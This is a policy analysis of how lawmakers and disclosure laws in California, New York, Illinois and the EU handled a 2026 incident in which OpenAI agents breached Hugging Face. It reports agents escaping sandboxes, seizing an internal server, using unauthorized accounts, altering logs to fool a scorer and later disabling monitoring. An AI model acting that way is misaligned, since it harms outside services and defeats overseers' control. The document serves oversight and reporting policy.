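OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR said it had flagged every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some editing decisions, but it stood by its findings. Any investigator who needs a company's goodwill to be invited back faces that pressure.

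OpenAI deserves some credit for extending METR's access. It first offered two days, then invited METR back twice after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. The collection of transcripts grew from about 285 to 1,300, and METR substantially revised its report as a result. Conclusions based on the first visit alone would have been weaker, and OpenAI had sole discretion over whether to allow more visits.

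METR says a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder. Congress could give an outside body a right to this access after a serious incident. Even without a new law, a committee could ask for the private report that METR gave OpenAI. It contains over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

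### What Congress asked for, and what it received

The first formal request came on August 3 from Republican Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez. They asked OpenAI for a briefing as soon as possible, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

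A week later, 29 House Democrats sent Altman a much more demanding letter, with 23 questions, many in several parts, and a deadline of August 24. They also asked OpenAI to publish the logs. The letter, released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), covers the timeline, the models, earlier escapes and the company's rules for reporting incidents. A similar letter to Anthropic contained 17 questions.

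Anthropic replied on the deadline and OpenAI replied a week late. Casar called both replies insufficient and set a new deadline of September 15 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026)). The table compares some of the questions sent to OpenAI with what OpenAI and METR had published, and with the gaps that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) listed in its follow-up letter.

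| Question to OpenAI | Answer by September 2 |
|---|---|
| When did the escape and the breach happen, and who noticed first? | Answered: OpenAI gave dates, and Hugging Face noticed first |
| Which models took part? | Partly: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model |
| When did OpenAI first learn that its models could get out? | Largely answered: a team saw forbidden internet access around May 26 |
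| What were the agents trying to do? | Largely answered by METR; the exact instructions remained unpublished |
| How often have models reached the internet without permission? | No count |
| How often in the past year did internally deployed models exceed their authority, and whom did OpenAI tell? | No count |
| What risk level had OpenAI assigned to the models before the test? | Unanswered, according to Casar |
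| Did OpenAI tell law enforcement or any other government agency? | OpenAI named none, according to Casar |

OpenAI gave better answers about the events than about how often such incidents occur. The missing counts matter most, because without them nobody can tell whether the breach was a rare event. According to Casar, Anthropic did not answer the question about the past year either.

The letter probably deserves little credit for the answers that did come, because OpenAI had announced its technical report and METR's involvement in July, before the Democrats wrote. Some of their demands were poorly chosen. No honest developer could "guarantee" that an incident will never recur, and publishing every log might have exposed credentials and methods of attack. Casar wrote that the agents had tried to alter logs "to avoid detection", which could suggest that they were hiding from people, but METR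 found evidence that they were mainly trying to fool the scorer.

The larger difficulty was that the signatories belonged to the minority, so they could not call hearings or issue subpoenas (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, 2026). On the same day, Casar and 18 colleagues had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to schedule hearings with the chief executives (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). OpenAI could leave questions unanswered, though doing so would bring bad publicity. It is also unclear whether Section 1001, the false-statements law, would cover a reply to individual members rather than to a committee.

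Ogles and Ramirez asked for less but had more leverage, since a company that refuses a subcommittee chairman risks a subpoena from the full committee. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican chairman, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. He too could seek a subpoena, subject to the Senate's stricter rules. Hawley loses his chairmanship in January, so a subpoena would then depend on a Democratic chair taking up the inquiry.

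The Democrats' 23 questions will carry more weight at the same time, because Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, whose new chair could resend the unanswered ones as a formal request and follow it with a subpoena. The committee can also depose the engineers who handled the June 27 and July 5 alerts.

Altman had meanwhile been meeting lawmakers in private. He came to Washington in late July, and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, planned to host him. Warner's spokesperson would not reveal the agenda, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outside the meetings, a reporter asked Altman whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, and he answered, "I mean there could be, yeah," according to the Free Press Journal.

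On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. Senators may have learned more in private, but the public cannot compare what Altman told them with what OpenAI published later. Australian lawmakers instead held a hearing on October 6.

### Designing a duty to report

Disclosure would depend less on a company's goodwill or a committee's persistence if it were a legal duty. Some state laws already set reporting deadlines, but the incidents show that other choices matter too.

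A law that required companies to report incidents only after serious harm would have covered the Hugging Face incident but might have missed the takeover of OpenAI's own server two weeks earlier. Lawmakers could draw a better trigger for reporting from the House Democrats' letter, which asks about any model that leaves its sandbox, enters a system without permission, obtains credentials nobody issued to it, evades monitoring or changes its own permissions. A company can check its records for these events without first having to settle how much damage they did.

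Requiring everything on that list for every attempt, though, could produce more reports than the recipient can review. OpenAI reviewed millions of model runs after the breach, and its researchers told METR that the models had generally tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. A sensible rule would require companies to report promptly when an agent reaches an outside system or takes administrator control of an internal one, and to provide a quarterly count of all other attempts.

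**When the clock starts.** Suppose the law had allowed three days, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due | Timing relative to the breach, which began July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| First security alert, June 27 | June 30 | 11 days before |
| OpenAI finds that agents control its server, July 5 | July 8 | 3 days before |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | 12 days after |

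OpenAI would have met the last deadline easily, since it publicly disclosed the incident on July 21. Which event starts the deadline matters more than whether the deadline is, say, one day or three. An early report would not have stopped the attack by itself, but an official who received it might have asked why OpenAI was restarting the tests on July 7.

If the reporting deadline runs only from when a company learns of an incident, companies also have a reason not to look for incidents. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have gone three months without reporting the April breach and still complied. The law could instead count from when a company should reasonably have known, but that date could be disputed afterward. Requiring developers to monitor their agents and review the logs on a schedule would be easier to enforce. Even the simplest rule would have brought earlier notice of the Medicare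 incident, since three days from August 31 is September 3, a week before the Australian government heard about it.

Anthropic's breaches took place in an environment that Irregular ran. The UK AI Security Institute separately found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted without permission against real people or services during its own tests. Both the developer and the tester should have to report such incidents, because otherwise each may assume the other has.

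Companies should first notify those affected, who may have to change passwords or shut something down. They should also send the full report to a government office. In mid-July, Hugging Face had evidence of an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had records of agents that had repeatedly escaped. The two companies did not match their evidence until July 20. An office with both companies' evidence might have made the connection earlier. A requirement to report only to American agencies would not have helped Australia, so the law should also require companies to notify foreign governments whose systems an agent enters.

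Proposals before Congress in July were more modest. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Warner bill that would create a voluntary reporting system, and a program in the House defense bill that would cover AI incidents within the Pentagon. A voluntary system would probably have missed the June takeover, because the staff who saw the first signs did not think them serious enough to stop the test.

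Public reports should leave out unpatched flaws, working credentials and the identities of some victims. In its own report, OpenAI identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1". Developers will also want to keep details of unreleased models from competitors. A short public notice backed by a complete confidential report would address most of these concerns. The notice should at least say when the event happened, when it was discovered and when victims were first warned, because companies lose little by revealing these dates and outsiders can use them to measure delay.

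Near misses should count as incidents, at least when an agent gets past a barrier without harming anyone outside. The events of late June were near misses, and they gave OpenAI its best chance to prevent what followed. But companies will hesitate to write down embarrassing failures if plaintiffs or regulators can use every report against them. Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting American pilots report their mistakes to a NASA program, which removes their names before sharing the reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect with only a handful of frontier developers, since readers could often guess the company. Congress could instead limit penalties for near misses that a company reports on time and keep full penalties for those it hides.

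A disclosure duty that begins when a product reaches customers would have exempted the most serious incident in the table, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack. The term "internal deployment" may also be too narrow, since a company could argue that a model still in training or testing has not been deployed. The statute should name training, testing and internal use separately, as the Democrats' letter did.

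## Two sworn hearings: the New York City Council and Nvidia's chief executive

OpenAI and Anthropic could leave some of the House Democrats' questions unanswered because the members who wrote the letters could not compel a response. Lawmakers had more leverage at two hearings later in 2026. The New York City Council threatened AI developers with subpoenas and questioned them under oath, and the Senate Banking Committee took sworn testimony from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. The subpoena threats were effective at getting companies to attend, but they did not ensure that the witnesses knew the answers.

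### Whom the companies sent to New York

The council held its hearing on October 5. Meta agreed to take part, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Speaker Julie Menin (Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, though it said it wanted to work with the city (CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*).

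The council then announced that it would ask a state court to enforce the subpoena. SpaceXAI agreed to testify two days later, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, and its witness appeared by video on October 16.

| Company | Witness | Job | What preceded the appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team | Threat of a subpoena |
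| OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer | Head of policy development and operations | Threat of a subpoena |
| Google | Alice Friend | Director of AI and emerging technology policy | Threat of a subpoena |
| Meta | Shane Cahill | AI policy director for legislation | Agreement to attend |
| SpaceXAI | Gabriela Castillo Madrid | Senior manager of global government affairs | Subpoena, then notice of court action |

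Judging by their titles, only Graham did technical work. The other four worked in policy or government affairs.

Menin began by asking the four companies present on October 5 how they "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer answered, "I don't know," according to the Wall Street Journal's Dugan. She added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk, and called the answers "troubling at best".

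Dwyer's "I don't know" was probably honest, since nobody has an accepted way to calculate such a number. The rest of her answer deserved a follow-up question about what OpenAI believes. If even 1% is unacceptable, OpenAI must believe that the risk is lower, that the company is running an unacceptable risk, or that the danger would be just as great if it stopped. Someone could also have asked Graham whether any decision at Anthropic depends on Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

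The council also asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she was not involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Devin Kim, a former SpaceXAI employee, told the council that the company had fired him after he raised safety concerns, and that only three of its 200 technical staff had worked on safety training. Castillo Madrid testified on October 16 that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

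An honest "I don't know" is not perjury, so a company takes little legal risk by sending someone who was not involved. Nobody has shown that OpenAI or SpaceXAI chose their witnesses for that reason, but the questions go unanswered either way.

Former employees were far more willing to estimate the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the council that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", and that this could cause human extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a "reasonably high chance" that the United States was building its own adversary in the form of misaligned AI.

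These forecasts need the same scrutiny as an executive's. Coxon put the chance of losing control above one half, but he said only that extinction "could" happen, without giving a probability, and the remarks reporters quoted contain no date. CBS News says he had earlier warned that AI could destroy humanity by 2030. Turner's phrase could mean 20% or 70%. Members could have asked both men what would count as losing control, by when they expected it, and what they had seen at work that led them to expect it. Coxon's answer to the last question would have been especially useful, because his inside knowledge was only weeks old. He also said that AI systems were approaching the point where they could improve themselves, a claim that a committee could check against Anthropic's records.

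### Huang's assurances about smuggling

Nvidia designs chips that AI developers use to train and run their models. American rules bar it from selling some of its most advanced chips to China, and lawmakers feared that buyers elsewhere were passing them on to China, a practice officials call diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, came under suspicion. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

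For more than a year, Huang had said that his company had looked for the problem and not found it. Legislators will often hear this kind of assurance from AI developers.

| Date | Setting | Sworn? | What Huang said |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2025 | Trade show in Taipei | No | There was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" |
| November 2025 | Bloomberg interview | No | Nvidia had checked and found "no diversion" |
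| Not public | In person, to members of the Senate Banking Committee | No public record | Smuggling was not an issue, according to Senator Pete Ricketts |
| December 1, 2026 | Closed House interview | Yes | Some chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks |
| December 3, 2026 | Public Senate hearing | Yes | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |

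The Taipei remark comes from CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, and Ricketts' account comes from an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the closed interview in a statement quoted in Republic World's *Huang Admitted Chip Diversion to China Under Oath, Flags White House Intervention*.

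Huang was under oath at both the Senate hearing and the House interview. Senator Elizabeth Warren repeatedly reminded him that he was under oath, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. She read out his Bloomberg interview and asked whether chips were being diverted when he gave it. He replied that, based on Nvidia's investigations at the time, "we did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China". When she asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true, he would not answer yes or no and said, "I made statements that were truthful."

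Huang had made a claim about data centers around the world, and under oath he defended a claim about one customer.

The dates make Huang's November 2025 assurance look worse. He testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, the month of the Taipei remark, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June. In November, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion.

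This doesn't prove that Huang lied. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, and Huang said he could not recall when he learned of it. Nvidia acted after some Megaspeed staff resisted an inspection of their systems (CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*). Their resistance is suspicious, but it doesn't establish diversion. Still, anyone weighing Huang's assurance in November 2025 would have wanted to know that Nvidia had stopped selling to a customer after some of its staff resisted an inspection.

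His defense also weakened his earlier statements. WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports that he told senators the supply chain was so complex that it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where the chips ended up. If so, Nvidia's failure to find diversion was never strong evidence that none had occurred. Lawmakers could have learned this in 2025 by asking how many data centers Nvidia had inspected, who chose them and whether anyone had refused an inspection.

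AI developers should face the same questions when they say they have no evidence that a model has acted without permission. For about three months after its models' first breach, Anthropic could truthfully have said it had no such evidence, because it had not yet searched its records.

It is hard to say how much the oath contributed to Huang's change of position. By December he had also faced a year of press reports on smuggling, and had briefly lost his job in a scandal over an undisclosed affair with a former Megaspeed executive. He came at the committee's request, without a subpoena. He had refused Warren's invitation to a June hearing, when her party was in the minority, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

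At the end of the hearing, senators of both parties voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves Nvidia's exports, if he fails to appear on December 17. Like New York's threat, a conditional subpoena gives a voluntary witness a reason to keep his promise. It is weaker at the end of a Congress, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, acknowledged that Lutnick could probably wait until the new Congress convenes in January.

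### Questions that a witness can answer

Menin's question about catastrophe asked for a number that her witnesses did not have. A committee could get at the same concern with three questions about things a company already knows:

1. Since January, has anyone who advises on releases at your company written down a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe? If so, what were the figure, the event, the period it covered and the evidence behind it?
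2. Which tests for catastrophic risks did you run on your newest model before releasing it, and which dangerous capabilities could you not rule out?
3. Which test result would make you withhold a model, and who can decide to release it anyway?

A "no" to the first question would also be informative, because it would mean that the company had not tried to estimate the danger of a technology it is building and its own leaders call dangerous. The third question is close to Menin's request that the four companies commit, under oath, not to release a model that failed an internal or outside test (EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York sobre los riesgos*). That was a good request, but the commitment means little unless the company also says what counts as failing, since developers set most of their own passing standards.

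A committee also has to put its questions to the right witness. Teter spent nine and a half hours with House members the day after Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter "knew all the answers" and contradicted Huang in several places, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Asking both men who was really in charge of export compliance was particularly productive, because Huang had named Teter and Teter said it wasn't really him. A committee could separately ask an AI company's chief executive and its head of safety who has the power to stop a training run.

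Chief executives should still testify, because only they can account for their own public statements and make promises for the whole company, but it is better to hear them last. By the time Huang reached the Senate, Teter had told the House that the former Megaspeed executive had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia. According to Meeks, Huang had not mentioned this in his own House interview. He confirmed it when a senator asked.

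Committees can also borrow a practice from civil lawsuits. Under federal rules, a party can list the topics for a deposition and require a company to send someone prepared to testify about what the company knows, not just what she knows personally. A committee could have used its invitation to ask OpenAI for someone who knew why the researchers had left.

Senators should get the relevant documents before a hearing. Asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, Huang said, "Not that I recall," and added that to his knowledge law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records (1news.az's *Senators grill Jensen Huang*). Officials say that Commerce had asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Both accounts could be true if the request went to the company and never reached him, and a senator who had the request in hand could have settled the matter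 quickly. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is now demanding the Commerce letters that would show what the government told Nvidia.

Records can disappear in the meantime. Meeks said Huang routinely deleted text messages. In the hearing's opening minutes, Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve every relevant document (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The new committees should send AI developers similar demands in January, before they invite anyone to testify, and the demands should specifically cover agents' logs and internal messages about incidents.

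Some answers will be missing when the hearing ends. Staff should send the company a list of every "I don't know" and "I do not recall", set a deadline for written answers, and ask who supplied each one. A witness who honestly can't remember when he learned about a customer's ban can look it up in his email. Section 1001, the false-statements law, can cover these written replies too.

### Performance, and what belongs behind closed doors

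Members of Congress have an incentive to make good television at hearings. Each has only a few minutes, and a clip of an angry exchange reaches more voters than a patient series of questions about dates. Senator John Kennedy asked Huang whether he thought Elvis was still alive, and Warren asked if he was the only chief executive who did not read front-page stories about his own business. Neither question was likely to produce information. Companies also play to the public. Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had "made clear Nvidia's compliance with export control laws", but few of the senators would describe the hearing that way.

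The objection is fairly strong. The main admission, that some chips had reached China, first came in the closed House interview. According to Mast, Teter also gave detailed accounts there of Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. But Huang was not forthcoming in private. He spent nearly 12 hours with House members, and Mast said the phrases they heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

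Public hearings do some things better than closed ones. At the Senate hearing, the public heard Huang's admission in his own words, whereas they knew of the closed hearing only through lawmakers' summaries. Theatrical demonstrations can also produce evidence. In New York, Menin showed that SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok, could generate a sexualized image of her within seconds, which tested the company's safeguards better than another question about its policies would have.

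Some subjects belong in closed session, including unpatched security flaws, the protection of model weights and the details of tests for biological weapons. A public answer could help an attacker, and a witness worried about that will say very little.

Secrecy does the most damage when nobody keeps a record. Huang had personally assured committee members that smuggling was not an issue, Ricketts told him, but the public has only the senator's word for it. Huang met the committee's Republicans behind closed doors in December 2025, and most of those who attended declined to discuss it, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). It is unclear whether he gave the assurance at that meeting. With a transcript, Ricketts could have read Huang's words back to him, as Warren did with the Bloomberg interview.

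Committees should therefore transcribe closed sessions, let the company propose cuts, decide which to accept, and publish the edited transcript. Bringing a stenographer to every informal briefing, such as the meetings Sam Altman held with lawmakers over the summer, would be excessive. Instead, an aide can write to the company the same week, summarize what its executive said about present risks and timelines, and ask it to correct any mistakes.

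## Disclosure laws already enacted: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose certain safety information whether or not Congress holds a hearing. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits Illinois requires begin in 2028. Congress can learn a good deal from these disclosures about companies' procedures, but much less about what their next models will be able to do.

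### Three state laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September 2025 he signed a compromise, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which mainly requires transparency. A California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

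Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 the legislature replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose text is much closer to California's. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes most of its wording from the California and New York laws.

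The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more than frontier models. One part deals with general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on developers of models that may pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 fills in details such as reporting deadlines. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

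| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | Over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | None |
| Published | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
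| Sent confidentially to government | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; safety framework and model report under the code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Internal use | In the framework and the confidential summaries | Same | Same | Largely exempt if purely internal |
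| Employees who report | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own | Similar to California | EU whistleblower rules, since August 2026 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | No yearly audit; the European Commission can evaluate a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
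| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws define catastrophic risk identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

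A company writes its own safety framework but must follow it or face a fine. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but a fairly weak one, because the company can change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that is about to break a promise can therefore remove it first, and the public might not find out for a month.

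Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the fines apply only to large developers. If a laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell trained a frontier model and concealed an incident, none of the three states could fine it under these laws.

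A $1 million penalty is small even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, at 0.2% of its yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue (an illustrative figure), it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

### How a compute threshold works, and why it goes out of date

For the standard type of language model, researchers usually estimate training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, with a simple formula:

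training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

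6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just under the states' threshold of 10^26. But the state laws also count later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. If those stages add 10%, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26 and the laws apply. The same model would have crossed the EU's threshold about a tenth of the way through its first training run.

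The main advantage of this method is that a developer can do the calculation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The state definitions cover a company as soon as it begins a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations.

The weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, so a fixed threshold could go out of date quickly.

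| Year | Compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 | Over the states' threshold? | Over the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Barely |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

The laws would still cover the leading companies, because they spend more on each generation of models, but would not cover companies a year or two behind, whose models might by then be as dangerous as today's best. California's legislators anticipated this and wrote in SB 53 that smaller developers might later need additional legislation.

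Besides improving efficiency, a developer can get around a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the larger model's ability for far less compute. It can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves the results without more training.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered. Only the legislature can change the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust its threshold without new legislation and can designate a model that falls below it. Congress would do better to copy the European approach, because a threshold written into a federal statute could be obsolete before both chambers agreed on a new one.

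### What counts as an incident

The difference between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours has attracted a lot of attention, but the definition of an incident matters more. News reports sometimes make the laws sound broader than they are. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behavior by autonomous systems as examples of what companies must report. The statutes actually require reports of only four kinds of event:

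- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind does not require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

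The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it probably did not qualify under the first three. The fourth is arguable, since the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer. A later case seems closer to qualifying. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Before any deadline began, OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

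Newsom in effect conceded the point on September 18, when he ordered state agencies to propose a definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The proposals he published two months later include wider incident reporting and baseline standards set by the state (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). They will not bind anyone until the legislature passes them.

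The EU also counts serious harm to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as serious incidents, and its code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the EU rules apply mainly to models on the European market, so they might not cover an unreleased research model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Employees and outside assessors

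SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public.

If a company fires an employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee monthly updates and pass her concerns to directors and officers every quarter.

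The job requirement leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. For example, an engineer who maintains servers might find agents leaving messages for one another, but managing safety risks may not be part of her job. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation, but what she saw might be dangerous without being illegal. It is also unclear whether a "federal authority" includes a congressional committee, and Congress could settle that by directly protecting disclosures to its committees.

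The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labor law. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois bill largely follows California's law but omits its rule on the burden of proof.

Illinois goes further than the others on audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must have an independent third party audit it every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer substantially complied, how it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reporting to verification.

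The statute limits the audit to compliance with the section on frameworks and model reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report a serious incident. Auditors also don't have to test any models or judge whether a framework is strict enough. The company sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and the law does not clearly entitle officials to the full version.

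California has started to create a supply of AI assessors. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies authorized to check a developer's safety claims and practices. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

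Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an assessor. In his order of September 18, Newsom asked for advice on whether to make developers host a verification organization on site, which suggests that SB 813 does not already require it. Starting with the assessors still makes sense, because few people outside the companies can do this work and Illinois will need some of them within about a year.

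### What the laws have produced so far

The most visible result is the published frameworks, though the California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already published such documents voluntarily. The law's main contribution is that a large developer now risks a fine if it ignores its own framework. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the frameworks became stricter after the law took effect.

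The number of incidents companies have reported to California is not public. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one about Hugging Face. The office's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, as is the attorney general's first summary of reports from employees. Both will be anonymized and aggregated. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

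No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 has become public. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, but reporters describe the suit as based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

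Bonta's choice of older laws illustrates two limits of SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he describes, but SB 53 offers only fines of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws are also broad enough to cover an attack that SB 53's definition of an incident probably misses.

Bonta's investigation produced a count of incidents, which House Democrats had requested from OpenAI but not received. He said in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The definition of an incident is unclear, so the figure could include minor cases.

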